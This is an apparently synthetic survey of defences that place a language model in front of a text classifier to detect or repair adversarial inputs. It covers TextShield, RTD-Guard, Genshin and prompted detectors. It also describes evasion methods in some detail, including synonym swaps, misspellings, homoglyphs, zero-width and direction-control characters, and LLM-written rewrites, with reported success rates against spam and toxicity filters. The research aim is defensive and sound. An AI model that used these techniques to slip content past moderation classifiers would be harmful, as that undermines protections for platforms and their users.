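# Language models as detectors and correctors of adversarial inputs to classifiers

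## Adversarial inputs and the place of a language model in front of a classifier

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of categories, such as spam and legitimate mail, or toxic and harmless comments. Changing a few letters or words can often make it assign the wrong label while leaving the meaning intact for a human reader. An adversarial input is a text altered on purpose to have this effect, for instance by a spammer trying to get past a filter. Many defences retrain the classifier. Others leave it unchanged and put a language model in front of it to flag altered inputs, rewrite them, or do both. The classifier is then called the downstream classifier, and it receives whatever the language model passes on.

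### What counts as an adversarial input

Write f for the classifier, x for an ordinary input and y for its true label. An altered text x′ is an adversarial input when

- f(x) = y (the classifier was right before the change),
- f(x′) ≠ y (it is wrong after the change), and
- the true label of x′ is still y.

Researchers find the last condition the hardest to guarantee. In a simple example from *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020), a program that picks replacement words to fit the grammar may turn "the food was good" into "the food was bad". A sentiment classifier that labels the first sentence "positive" and the second "negative" is correct both times, so this is not a valid attack.

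An attack program cannot look up the true label of a sentence it has just produced, so researchers use a similarity score instead. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) accepts x′ only if Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε, where Sim compares the two sentences as vectors and ε is a threshold. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) imposes a condition of the same form. The score is a rough substitute, partly because whether a swap changes the label depends on the task. Replacing "kid" with "girl" rarely matters in a film review. It can matter a lot in an entailment task, where the classifier has to say whether one sentence follows from another, because "a kid with red hat is running" entails "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running". Jin and colleagues list this among the errors of their own attack. Of two versions of Garg and Ramakrishnan's attack, the one with the higher average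 similarity scores produced texts that human annotators labelled less accurately.

Human checks give a rough idea of how often the third condition fails. In Jin and colleagues' tests, people gave the original and altered sentences the same label 92% of the time for film reviews and 85% of the time for entailment pairs. Li and colleagues report that human readers correctly recognised 94.9% of their altered texts. In Garg and Ramakrishnan's tests on three datasets, annotators identified the sentiment of the original texts with 90% to 96% accuracy and that of the altered versions with 79% to 85% accuracy. Some of the shortfall in these figures is ordinary disagreement, since annotators do not score 100% on unaltered text either. Even so, perhaps one in ten of the "successful attacks" in this literature is not an adversarial input under the definition above.

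Lin, Tanaka and Zhao (2024), in *Large Language Model Sentinel*, describe an attack that changed a review from "a charming and often affecting journey" to "not a charming and often affecting journey". Their language model left the "not" in place, and they count this as a failure of the defence. It is hard to see what else the model should have done, since the sentence it received was negative and it had no access to the original.

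### How the standard attacks work

Attacks change text at the level of characters, words or whole sentences. Li and colleagues moved a convolutional network's output on a film review from 99.8% negative to 81.0% positive with character-level edits such as a space inside "awful" and a missing letter in "cliches". Jin and colleagues flipped a recurrent network's sentiment label with a word-level attack that replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". In *An LLM can Fool Itself*, Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023) made a sentence-level change by adding the meaningless handle "@kjdjq2" to the end of a review that found a corny film "kind of heartwarming, nonetheless". GPT-3.5 labelled the original positive and the new version negative.

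Five attacks recur in tests of defences, and four of them share a two-step recipe. The attacker usually works in the black-box setting, which means sending texts to the classifier and seeing only the label and the confidence scores that come back. The first step finds the words that matter. In Jin and colleagues' version, the attacker deletes each word w in turn and records how far the confidence in the true label falls:

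I(w) = F_y(x) − F_y(x without w)

The second step edits the words in descending order of I(w) until the label flips or no words are left. The attacks differ mainly in the kind of edit they make.

DeepWordBug, introduced in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018), misspells the words a classifier relies on most, changing "artist" to "artsit" or "artst", for example. Word-based classifiers look words up in a finite dictionary and treat every misspelling it lacks as the same "unknown" entry, so they lose the information those words carried.

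TextFooler, an attack by Jin and colleagues, replaces important words with synonyms. For each one, it collects up to 50 near neighbours in a space of word vectors and drops those that have a different part of speech or make the sentence too dissimilar to the original. If any remaining candidates flip the label, it picks the one of those closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise it picks the candidate that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word. The attack cut the accuracy of BERT, a 2018 language model that the team had trained to classify film reviews, from 86.0% to 11.5% while changing 16.7% of the words. When the team changed the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%, so most of the damage comes from targeting important words.

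TextBugger combines character and word edits. It tries inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, substituting a lookalike character ("fo0lish") and replacing the word with one close in meaning ("silly"), then keeps the edit that most worsens the classifier's prediction. Li and colleagues tested it against commercial services available only through an API (an interface for sending requests to somebody else's server), and report a 100% success rate on film reviews against Amazon's. Garg and Ramakrishnan's BAE masks a word, or inserts a mask beside it, and uses BERT to fill the masked position. The results read more naturally than TextFooler's.

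PromptAttack, by Xu and colleagues, has a language model write the adversarial input instead of following a recipe. The prompt contains the original sentence and its true label, a request for a new sentence with the same meaning that would get a different label, and one of nine editing instructions, such as changing at most two letters or paraphrasing. If too many words have changed or the similarity to the original is too low, a filter rejects the new sentence and the attack returns the original. The researchers used GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both to write the adversarial inputs and as the classifiers under attack.

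Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, point out that TextAttack, a software library many researchers use to run adversarial attacks, includes only methods from before 2021. Good results against the library's attacks are therefore weak evidence that a defense will work against newer ones.

### Where the language model goes

With a language model g in front of a classifier f, the system predicts f(g(x)) instead of f(x). Given an adversarial input x′, g should produce text that f labels correctly, so that f(g(x′)) = y. Given an ordinary input, it should not make the prediction worse. Recovering the exact original, g(x′) = x, would be enough to correct an adversarial input, and *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (Gupta, Blum and colleagues, 2023) trains its model to do this. But exact recovery isn't necessary. If an attacker has misspelt "terrific", a rewrite that says "wonderful"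 will usually work just as well.

The simplest of the pipeline's three forms is detect and reject, where g is only a detector, which decides whether somebody has manipulated the input. Inputs that pass go to f unchanged, and the rest get no label or go to a person. This form never alters a text, so it cannot garble one. Its weak points are the attacks it misses and its false alarm rate, the share of unmanipulated inputs that it flags. A false alarm in a spam filter may take a minute of somebody's time, but in a service with no staff to review rejected messages, it leaves a legitimate user without an answer.

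In the second form, g acts on every input as a corrector, a component that rewrites an input to remove the manipulation (many papers call this purification). This removes the risk that a separate detector misses an attack, but it exposes every ordinary input to over-correction, a rewrite that changes the meaning or label of a text that needed no repair. Designers try to limit this by teaching g when to leave a text alone. Gupta and colleagues include unaltered sentences in the training data, each paired with itself as the desired output. Lin and colleagues instead instruct the model in the prompt that only some sentences are under attack and that natural ones should stay as they are. In effect, their model has to detect and correct in one pass, without reporting which sentences it took to be manipulated.

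In the third form, gated correction, a detector d runs first and the corrector g rewrites only the inputs that d flags. The system outputs f(g(x)) for flagged inputs and f(x) for the rest, so over-correction can affect only clean inputs that d flags by mistake. The drawback is that the errors of the two parts compound. If the detector catches 80% of attacks and the corrector repairs 70% of those, the system recovers 56%. Gupta and colleagues describe ADFAR, a defence from 2021, as working this way, but with random word changes instead of a language model's rewrite. ADFAR also retrains the classifier, so it loses one of the main attractions of the approach, which is leaving the classifier unchanged.

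A component that only edits text is practical because it works without changes to the classifier. Many organisations rent their classifier through an API and cannot see or change its parameters. Others have several classifiers and would rather maintain one defence than retrain each. Where the classifier is itself a large language model, Lin and colleagues consider retraining close to impossible because of the cost. However, such a component adds a second model that somebody has to run and that an attacker can also target.

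Adversarial training, the best-known alternative, changes the classifier itself. For each training text, the trainer looks for the nearby variant with the highest loss, then adjusts the classifier's parameters to reduce that loss. For images, this search can follow gradients. Text is discrete, and Wang and Lin explain that the search takes so much computation that researchers often run it on the numerical vectors that represent words, where the highest-loss point may not correspond to any real sentence. Randomised smoothing is closer to a corrector because it can also leave the classifier unchanged. It alters many copies of the input at random, for example by swapping in synonyms, then classifies each copy and combines the answers. Within a specified set of word swaps, this can give a mathematical guarantee that the label will not change, which the rewriters of Gupta and colleagues and of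 Lin and colleagues do not offer. But smoothing needs many classifier calls per input, and its random edits also damage ordinary text. A corrector uses learned edits instead, in the hope that they do less damage.

### Measuring a defence

Clean accuracy is the share of unmanipulated inputs that the system classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that it still classifies correctly under attack. The attack success rate covers only the inputs that the system classified correctly before the attack, and is the share of those that it gets wrong afterward. As an example with invented counts, suppose a test set holds 100 inputs, and an attacker tries the classifier alone and then with a corrector in front.

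| | Classifier alone | With a corrector |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 90 | 88 |
| Of these, wrong after the attack | 63 | 22 |
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 88% |
| Attack success rate | 63/90 = 70% | 22/88 = 25% |
| Robust accuracy | 27% | 66% |

If the attack leaves already misclassified inputs unchanged, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times one minus the attack success rate, which here gives 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27. Gupta and colleagues instead report an "adversarial accuracy", defined as 100 minus the attack success rate. With the definitions above, that would be 30% and 75% here, not 27% and 66%, so comparing it with another team's robust accuracy requires a conversion.

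The attack success rate alone can also make a bad defence look good, because it excludes inputs that the defence causes the classifier to misclassify before any attack. On a three-way entailment task, Gupta and colleagues found that a smoothing method had the highest adversarial accuracy against TextFooler, but its clean accuracy was 41.4%, compared with 83.5% for the undefended classifier.

Query count is the average number of texts the attacker has to send to the system per input. A higher count makes an attack harder to carry out against a service that charges or limits its users. TextFooler needed 166 queries on average against BERT for film reviews of about 20 words, and 1,134 for reviews of about 215 words. A cap on queries makes any defence look better. Gupta and colleagues set no cap, and noted in 2023 that the field had no established protocol for such tests.

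Results also depend on which system the attacker targeted. AdvGLUE is a collection of adversarial inputs designed to attack BERT-type models. Xu and colleagues found that its film-review examples had a success rate of 33.04% against GPT-3.5, while PromptAttack, which targeted GPT-3.5 itself, reached 75.23%. They conclude that examples built against one model cannot properly measure the robustness of another. Adding a corrector raises the same problem, and researchers test correctors in two ways.

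In a fixed-example test, the tester attacks the undefended classifier f, without using the corrector g, and keeps the inputs that fool it. The tester then passes each saved input x′ through g and counts how many of the resulting labels f(g(x′)) are correct.

In a whole-pipeline attack, the attacker sends every candidate through the corrector g and then the classifier f, and keeps searching until f(g(x′)) is wrong. This usually gives a lower robust accuracy, because the search can also find inputs that the corrector fails to repair or makes worse.

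## Detecting manipulated text

A detector scores each text and flags it when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. The best published detectors catch well over 90% of attacks, but most of those figures come from tests on word swaps made by the standard attack programs. Fluent rewrites by a language model are much harder to catch, and the few published detection rates for them are often close to zero.

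### What can give an altered text away

The simplest signal is how improbable the text looks to a language model. Such a model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it, and the surprisal of word wᵢ is the negative logarithm of that probability:

s(wᵢ) = −log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

The average over all n words is the text's negative log-likelihood per word:

L(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

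Most papers report perplexity, e^L(x), which ranks texts in the same order as L(x). An attack that changes "artist" to "artsit" replaces a probable word with a very improbable string, so L(x) should rise.

Replacing a common word with a rare one raises the average surprisal less in a longer text. With natural logarithms, a word of probability 1/10 has a surprisal of 2.3 and a word of probability 1/10,000 has a surprisal of 9.2. Replacing the first with the second raises the average by about 0.35 in a 20-word review but by only 0.04 in a 160-word review, where ordinary differences between writers easily hide the increase.

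The measured results are weak. In *RTD-Guard*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) scored texts with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and set the threshold to flag 10% of unaltered texts. This caught 43.9% of the IMDB film reviews altered by TextFooler. It caught only 13.9% of the Yelp restaurant reviews altered by TF-adj, a version of TextFooler with extra fluency and grammar constraints, barely more than the 10% of unaltered reviews it flagged. Surprisal can also fail on crude edits. *EmoRAG* (2025) reports a test on documents with up to eight emoticons inserted at random places. Any threshold that caught most of the altered documents also flagged many unaltered ones.

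Word frequency is a signal that takes less computation to check. Attack programs that pick synonyms from a list often choose rare words, which appear only a few times in a classifier's training data. FGWS, a detector that Mozes and colleagues published in 2021, replaces the rare words in a text with their most common synonyms to neutralise the attack. It works well against PWWS, another synonym-swapping attack, but much less well against BAE, as expected, because BAE gets its replacements from BERT and these tend to be common words.

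Surprisal and word frequency depend only on the text, but other detectors also use the classifier's response to small changes. An attack program usually stops as soon as the label flips, so its text tends to sit just past the classifier's decision boundary, and undoing one or two of the edits often restores the original label. Ordinary text is usually more stable, since most classifiers tolerate a missing word or two. WDR, a 2022 detector by Mosca and colleagues, deletes each word in turn, records how the classifier's confidence changes, and passes the pattern to a second, trained classifier. This takes about one query per word, so checking the median IMDB review in Zhu, Li and colleagues' tests, which has 161 words, takes more than 160 calls to the protected classifier.

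### TextShield: detection from saliency

Gradients offer a shortcut for anyone who can see inside the classifier. Let F_y(x) be the classifier's confidence in the label y that it has just predicted, and let wᵢ now stand for the vector that represents word i. The saliency of the word is

rᵢ = ∂F_y(x) / ∂wᵢ,

or roughly how much the confidence would move if the word changed slightly. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TextShield*, built an early system on this measure that both detects and corrects. They start from an attacker who follows gradients. Such an attacker moves each word vector by an amount proportional to |rᵢ|, so the words with the highest saliency change most, and the saliencies of a manipulated text should form a recognisable pattern. Strictly, the derivation covers only attackers who use gradients. TextFooler and most of the other programs in the tests work by querying the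 classifier instead, so whether the signal carries over to them is an empirical matter.

The classifier first labels the text. TextShield then computes every word's saliency for that label in four ways: the plain gradient, a version that keeps only positive gradients, one that compares the text with a neutral reference input, and one that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Each of the four lists goes to its own small recurrent network, and a final layer combines their outputs into one verdict. If the verdict is "clean", the first label stands. If it is "adversarial", the corrector replaces the most salient words with their most frequent synonyms, and the classifier labels the new text. The synonyms come from a standard software library, not a language model.

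The detector has to learn from examples of attacks, so Shen and colleagues trained it on 2,000 successful adversarial sentences per class and the same number of ordinary ones. To check that it generalises, they left the attack they were about to test out of the training data. This is a good but partial precaution, because two of their four attacks are a genetic algorithm and an improved version of it, so a detector tested on one had usually trained on the other.

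Recall is the share of manipulated texts that the detector flags, and F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that really are manipulated. Across IMDB reviews, Yelp reviews and AG News, a collection of news items sorted by topic, reported F1 ranged from 89.9 to 97.5 out of 100, and recall from 90.0% to 98.3%. On a test set with equal numbers of manipulated and ordinary texts, those scores imply that the detector wrongly flags between 3% and 11% of ordinary texts.

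A BERT classifier for IMDB reviews correctly labelled 28.0% of TextFooler's texts on its own and 86.5% with the whole TextShield system. Other kinds of edit were harder to detect. Detection F1 fell to about 85 for an attack that swaps in lookalike characters and to between 77 and 81 for two attacks that alter whole sentences. Shen and colleagues suggest that sentence-level edits are more complicated than single-word edits and affect meaning at a higher level.

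TextShield adds a moderate delay. On one graphics card, a classification took 80 to 90 milliseconds with TextShield and 20 to 30 without it. A more serious restriction is that the defender needs the classifier's gradients, so anybody who rents a classifier through an API cannot use TextShield.

### RTD-Guard: detection with two queries

Zhu, Li and colleagues wanted to detect manipulated text without using gradients, examples of attacks or hundreds of queries. They noticed that ELECTRA, a language model published in 2020, had already been trained on a similar task. ELECTRA's training uses two networks. A generator hides about 15% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in a sentence and fills the gaps with plausible alternatives. A discriminator then classifies every token as original or replaced. TextFooler also replaces words with plausible alternatives, but it picks them to mislead a classifier.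 RTD-Guard, named after this "replaced token detection" task, uses the released discriminator unchanged.

1. The discriminator gives each token i a probability pᵢ that somebody has replaced it.
2. The system hides the k tokens with the highest probabilities behind a mask symbol, which produces a second text xᵐ. The standard setting is k = 5.
3. The protected classifier f labels both texts. If c is its label for the original text, the score is S = (f(x)_c − f(xᵐ)_c)², the squared change in its confidence in c.
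4. The system flags the text if S > 0.09, which corresponds to a change in confidence of more than 0.3.

In one worked example, a news item describes an email scam that targeted the head of a police "fraud squad". An attack replaced "fraud squad chief" with "hoax battalion leiter", which changed the classifier's label from science and technology, at 0.97 confidence, to world news, at 0.54. The discriminator flagged "hoax", "battalion" and most of "leiter", along with an unaltered "chief" elsewhere in the sentence. Masking these restored the science and technology label at 0.96. The discriminator does not have to find every altered word. In a sports item with eleven altered words, masking five of them restored the correct label at 0.98.

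The comparison below shows the percentage of each attack's texts that a detector caught on AG News when it wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary texts. GradMask, a 2022 detector, masks the words with the highest gradient-based saliency and checks for the same shift in confidence.

| Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adj | Seconds for 2,444 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal (GPT-2) | 69.5 | 66.2 | 23.0 | 31.4 | 123.1 |
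| Rare words (FGWS) | 82.4 | 91.0 | 65.0 | 64.1 | 78.3 |
| Saliency masking (GradMask) | 95.4 | 90.9 | 90.6 | 99.0 | 168.3 |
| Word deletion (WDR) | 96.5 | 94.2 | 91.4 | 94.1 | 384.1 |
| RTD-Guard | 97.5 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 100 | 35.3 |

Results on IMDB and Yelp were similar, with detection rates for RTD-Guard between 96.3% and 100%. The classifier alone took 8.9 seconds for the same 2,444 texts. One of RTD-Guard's two queries is the classification the service would have run anyway, so the method adds one query and one pass through ELECTRA. Even the smallest ELECTRA, with 14 million parameters compared with 335 million for the large version in the table, caught at least 90.9% of the manipulated texts from every attack on every dataset.

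Zhu, Li and colleagues give two reasons why looking for words that a language model finds unlikely in context should work better than using the classifier's own gradients. First, the attacker ranked words by their importance for the true label, but the defender has only the false label that the attack produced, and a ranking for the wrong label can point to the wrong words. Second, the most salient words in ordinary text are the ones that carry the meaning, such as the adjectives in a film review, so masking several of them changes the classifier's answer and sets off a false alarm. The words that look most out of place in ordinary text are typically names and rare terms, and masking these often leaves the answer unchanged. In line with this, GradMask's accuracy on clean texts fell sharply as the number of masked words grew, while RTD-Guard's overall score held steady or improved. Deleting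 the suspicious words or replacing them with a language model's guesses worked about as well as masking them.

These are the strongest detection results on word swaps, but the texts came from an existing benchmark of attacks on an undefended BERT classifier, and none of the attacks was designed to evade the detector. The researchers left out misspellings, which they expect a spell-checker to catch, and whole-sentence rewrites, which they consider less effective. The method also needs a discriminator trained on the language of the input.

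### From finding damage to repairing it

Misspellings are harder to undo than that suggests. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (August 2026), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues tested detection and repair using only the corrupted text, without access to the original or the list of altered words. Their setting differs from the rest of the literature in two ways. The typos were random rather than chosen to do damage, with adjacent letters swapped in 10% of words ("meltde" for "melted"). The corrupted text went to four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which answered questions about passages (the BoolQ benchmark) and solved school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

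The detector looks for rare words, high surprisal under a small language model, and fragmentation. A language model's tokeniser stores common words whole or in a few familiar pieces but splits a misspelling into more and stranger ones, so an unusually high number of pieces per letter suggests a typo. Fragmentation alone found the corrupted words with an F1 of 0.70 to 0.75, and a majority vote of the three signals reached 0.77 to 0.81.

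The repairer is a vocabulary lookup, not a large language model. It replaces each flagged word with the most frequent known word within two letter edits, ignoring the rest of the sentence. It restored 67.0% of the corrupted words. A cautious version, which allows one edit and leaves the word alone if it finds no good candidate, restored 69.9%. The reported false-repair rate of 22% to 25%, which comes from the detector, must be a share of the flagged words. If the detector had flagged 22% of all intact words, with only one word in ten corrupted, F1 could not have risen much above 0.5.

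Repairing two thirds of the damage produced no statistically significant gain in accuracy in any of eight combinations of model and task, and in one it caused a significant drop. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a wrong repair can do more harm than the typo, because a string like "meltde" is recognizably an error, while a wrong guess is a real word that changes the meaning without any sign of a mistake. Restoring the exact original tokens, which is possible only with the clean text, fully restored accuracy.

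Typos in numbers were the worst case. A typo that turns 48 into 84 leaves a valid number that is neither rare nor long enough to fragment, and checking it against a dictionary cannot reveal the error. Among mathematics problems that the models had solved without typos, they got 77% wrong when a number was corrupted and 33% wrong when the typos fell elsewhere.

Language-model correctors can use context that a lookup ignores, so these results don't show how well such correctors would work. In "The ice meltde faster," the rest of the sentence makes the correction obvious. But context would not help much with the 84.

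### Asking a language model directly

A more obvious method is to ask a capable language model whether somebody has tampered with the text. The model might detect an odd synonym, a misspelling in a suspicious place or a tag that doesn't belong, without training on attacks. Direct measurements of how well this works are scarce, partly because many of the prompts in use have the model inspect and rewrite a text in one step, which produces no yes-or-no answer to count.

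Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *From Insight to Exploit*. They told GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, both from 2024, to look for subtle, intentional changes designed to manipulate a model's output and to answer yes or no. The manipulated texts were spam, abusive comments and false news claims that a language model had rewritten until a classifier accepted them as harmless. The figures below give the percentage of texts that each model flagged for the more elaborate of the two attacks.

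| Kind of text | GPT-4o, manipulated | GPT-4o, ordinary | Llama-3-70B, manipulated | Llama-3-70B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 0.0 | 7.8 | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| Hate speech | 1.1 | 20.9 | 1.1 | 26.1 |
| Toxic comments | 4.1 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 30.7 |
| False news claims | 0.0 | 12.0 | 1.5 | 24.6 |
| Other spam | 0.0 | 5.9 | 3.3 | 7.1 |

The two models flagged ordinary texts more often than manipulated ones in 19 of the 20 comparisons across both attacks, which is worse than guessing. The likely reason is that the datasets consist of spam, insults and falsehoods, and the models seem to have taken hostile or dubious content as a sign of tampering. The manipulated texts read as calmer and more respectable, so the models flagged them less often.

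That calmer tone raises doubt about the attacks. Sultana and colleagues inspected the rewrites by hand and found that many abusive comments had become less abusive, so a classifier that called them harmless may sometimes have been right. This weakens the claim that the texts are adversarial inputs in the strict sense. It does less to justify the detectors' errors, because their task was to identify text that someone had altered to get past a model.

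Surprisal did no better on these rewrites. Sultana and colleagues computed perplexity with Llama-2-13B and set the threshold to flag at most 1% of clean texts. This filter missed 77% to 100% of the manipulated texts. A variant that scores windows of five tokens, so that averaging over a long message doesn't obscure one strange phrase, missed at least 97%.

The failure is specific to fluent edits. With a different prompt, the same two models caught every text where an attacker had pasted in a hidden instruction, and raised no false alarms. The test does not show how well a prompted model would detect TextFooler edits such as "hoax battalion leiter", which most readers would find strange, or how well the stronger models of 2026 would perform. Comparable figures for either appear to be missing.

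### Edits that leave no trace

Better models will presumably improve on those numbers, but there is a limit that no model can pass. Suppose that p(s) is the probability that an ordinary user sends the exact text s, that q(s) is the probability that an attacker sends it, and that π is the share of all inputs that attackers send. Then by Bayes' rule

P(manipulated | s) = π·q(s) / [π·q(s) + (1 − π)·p(s)].

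A detector that receives only s cannot justify more certainty than the probability of manipulation given s. For the police story containing "hoax battalion leiter", p(s), the probability of s in unmanipulated text, is practically zero, so the probability of manipulation is close to one. But when an attack inserts "not" into Lin and colleagues' "charming and often affecting journey", the result resembles sentences that disappointed viewers often write. The attacker's text can be identical to an honest review, and a detector has to give both the same score.

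Fluent synonym swaps can be hard to detect because the result may read like ordinary writing. If an attack replaces "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" in a review, a critic could well have written the new phrase. Added tags pose a similar problem. *UniGuardian* (2025) describes an attack in which appending "#Disappointed" to a favourable sentence about a film's jokes changed a language model's label from positive to negative. The tag clashes with the sentence, but a detector that flags every such clash will also flag genuine posts that are mixed or sarcastic.

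The classifier's response partly solves this problem. Strictly, it adds no information about s, since anyone with the text and the classifier can compute it, but it helps to estimate q(s). Most texts from attackers are just past the decision boundary, unlike most texts from ordinary users. This is presumably how RTD-Guard caught 98.1% of BAE's fairly natural texts on AG News, compared with 23.0% for surprisal. The response doesn't help with the inserted "not", because masking that word changes the sentiment of an honest review just as much.

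Information from outside the text, such as an earlier version of the document or a run of near-identical messages from one account, can distinguish manipulated text from ordinary text when the text alone is not enough. The detectors described here score each text by itself.

### Why most alarms can be false

The share π of manipulated texts matters as much as the detector's quality. Suppose a service receives 10,000 texts, 1% of them manipulated, and its detector catches 90% of attacks with a 5% false alarm rate.

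- Of the 100 manipulated texts, it flags 90.
- Of the 9,900 ordinary texts, it flags 495.
- Of the 585 flagged texts, 90 are manipulated, or about 15%.

So more than five out of six alarms concern people who did nothing wrong. Tests tend to understate this problem because researchers include a far higher share of attacks than a real service is likely to receive. *UniGuardian* tests detection of adversarial edits on a set in which half the texts are manipulated, while *EmoRAG* studies a database in which fewer than one text in 100,000 is. The next table shows what share of flagged texts would be manipulated in each situation, first for the detector in the example and then for one that catches 98% of attacks and flags 10% of clean texts, which is roughly RTD-Guard's level.

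| Share of inputs manipulated | 90% caught, 5% false alarms | 98% caught, 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 91% |
| 1% | 15% | 9% |
| 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.01% |

Under detect and reject, the service in the example rejects 495 legitimate texts to stop 90 attacks. Gated correction unnecessarily rewrites those 495 texts instead of rejecting them.

The usual way to reduce false alarms is to raise the detection threshold. If 1% of inputs are manipulated and the detector catches 90% of them, the false alarm rate has to drop to about 0.9% before half of the alarms are real. Few published scores apply at that rate. Zhu, Li and colleagues report detection rates only at a 10% false alarm rate, more than ten times higher, so it is unclear how much of RTD-Guard's 98% detection rate would remain at 0.9%.

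## Restoring misspelt and disguised words

A language model has the best chance of repairing a text when the attack changes only characters. Somebody who writes "pr1ze" to get past a spam filter still wants people to read "prize", so the disguise has to leave enough of the word for a human to recognise, and that is usually enough for a capable model too. In *Genshin*, Peng, Liu and Wang (2024) used GPT-3.5 to restore texts in which a program had randomly replaced about 15% of the characters. This recovered more than 90% of the accuracy that small classifiers had lost, compared with 40% to 68% when the program replaced whole words.

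### How small changes break a classifier

A classifier such as BERT processes text as tokens from a fixed list of about 30,000 rather than as letters, and a misspelling splits a word into several tokens. "Password" is a single token, but "passw0rd" might become "pass", "w", "0" and "rd". The classifier learned in training how "password" relates to the label, but that sequence of pieces rarely or never appeared in the training data. Changing one letter out of eight can therefore prevent the classifier from using the word as evidence.

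Several kinds of change have this effect:

- **Typing errors and shuffled letters.** "Machine learning" becomes "machine lreanign", which most people can still read.
- **Lookalike characters, or homoglyphs.** The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look the same on a screen, but computers store them under different codes.
- **Invisible characters.** A zero-width space takes up no room on the screen. Some tokenisers delete it, while others cut the word in two where it stands.
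- **Direction controls.** Unicode, the standard that gives every character its code, includes hidden marks for mixing right-to-left scripts such as Arabic with left-to-right ones. An attacker can use them to store letters in one order and display them in another, so a person sees "learning" while the program receives "lreanign".

Larger models are vulnerable too. Olatunji, Boenisch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)*, tested two systems that sort scientific papers by topic. Each combines a language model of 7 billion parameters with a component that encodes the graph of citation links between papers. The attack altered the text attached to each paper with lookalike characters or characters that control text direction, up to 10% of the average text length.

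The attacker did not need to query either system. A search program looked for edits that spoiled an English-to-French translation of the text, on the assumption that the same edits would obscure its meaning for other models. This assumption held up well. The table gives the percentage of papers classified correctly when the altered text arrived after training.

| Papers | System | Original text | Lookalikes | Reordered characters |
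|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | LLaGA | 71 | 32 | 20 |
| CiteSeer | GraphPrompter | 70 | 52 | 27 |
| PubMed | LLaGA | 90 | 36 | 28 |
| PubMed | GraphPrompter | 90 | 55 | 42 |

### What the letters and the context contribute

A corrector can draw on the letters that remain and on the surrounding words. Write s for the damaged string, c for its context and w for a candidate word. If the damage depends only on the word itself, then

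P(w | s, c) ∝ P(s | w) · P(w | c).

The first factor measures how likely the word is to end up as s, and the second measures how well it fits the sentence. In "The email came fomr my bank", "fomr" is one swap of neighbouring letters away from "form" and two away from "from". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "form" turns into "fomr" 1% of the time and "from" does so 0.1% of the time. By the first factor alone, "form" is ten times as likely as "from". But if "from" has a probability of 0.5 after "came" and "form" has a probability of 0.00001, the products are 0.0005 for "from" and 0.0000001 for "form", which makes "from" 5,000 times as likely.

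A language model does not carry out this calculation explicitly, but the formula shows that a good repair has to combine evidence from the letters and the context. Sometimes the context is not enough. In "The film was t3rrific", it allows "terrible" just as easily as "terrific", so a model that ignored the letters could reverse the sentiment and still produce a fluent sentence. *Close or Cloze?* (2025) was designed to separate recovering the word itself from guessing by context, as in a cloze (fill-in-the-blank) test. It covers nine attacks that exploit sound, typing errors or appearance.

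Context can usually identify the right word once the letters have narrowed the choice. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) studies words that become indistinguishable when their letters are shuffled, such as "form" and "from". The experiment masked such a word and compared the scores that BERT gave to each candidate. BERT scored the correct word highest in 96.6% of about 2.6 million sentences. With more extreme shuffling, which left ambiguous words in many more sentences, it was right in 97.0% of about 36 million. The word's frequency made almost no difference. But BERT only had to choose between given candidates, and few English words share the same letters, so its task was much easier than that of a corrector that must also generate the candidates.

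In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) tested the harder task of restoring whole sentences. They measured the result by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. Even with all the letters in every word shuffled, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, reduced the edit distance to the original by 95%. A sentence that started 100 edits away would end up about five edits away. The other models tested had serious difficulty with scrambling this severe.

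The test material came from three existing datasets, RealtimeQA, DREAM and AQuA-RAT. In a second task, the models answered questions about a scrambled passage, and GPT-4 kept a very high proportion of its original accuracy. This was surprising because scrambling destroys the familiar tokens that language models depend on. *Unnatural Error Correction* leaves open why GPT-4 did so well, since OpenAI had published little about the model.

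But scrambling keeps every letter of the word, which makes it a mild form of damage in one respect. Overwriting letters destroys information. Peng and colleagues tested what GPT-3.5 could do with overwritten letters when the context was useless as well. They strung random words together into 500 "sentences", replaced some of the characters at random and asked the model for the original. They scored each attempt with a normalised edit distance,

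EDR(a, b) = edit distance between a and b / length of the longer text,

which runs from 0 for identical texts to 1. The repairs brought the nonsense sentences no closer to the originals in any clear way. Once the program had replaced 30% or more of the characters, the attempts could even add errors. With real sentences, the same model made successful repairs when the program had altered between 5% and 35% of the characters. For GPT-3.5 at least, the remaining letters were of little use without a meaningful sentence around them.

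This is a practical weakness because many texts that need protection have little context. Usernames, search terms, product codes and two-word comments may contain a disguised word with nothing around it that helps identify it.

### Genshin: restore, classify, explain

Peng and colleagues built a system with three stages. GPT-3.5 rewrites the incoming text once, a BERT-type classifier labels the result, and a third component shows which words were responsible for the label. In the prompt, the researchers tell GPT-3.5 that an attacker may have added, deleted, swapped or replaced characters or words. They instruct it to restore the original text without changing its meaning, or to return the input unchanged if there is no trace of an attack.

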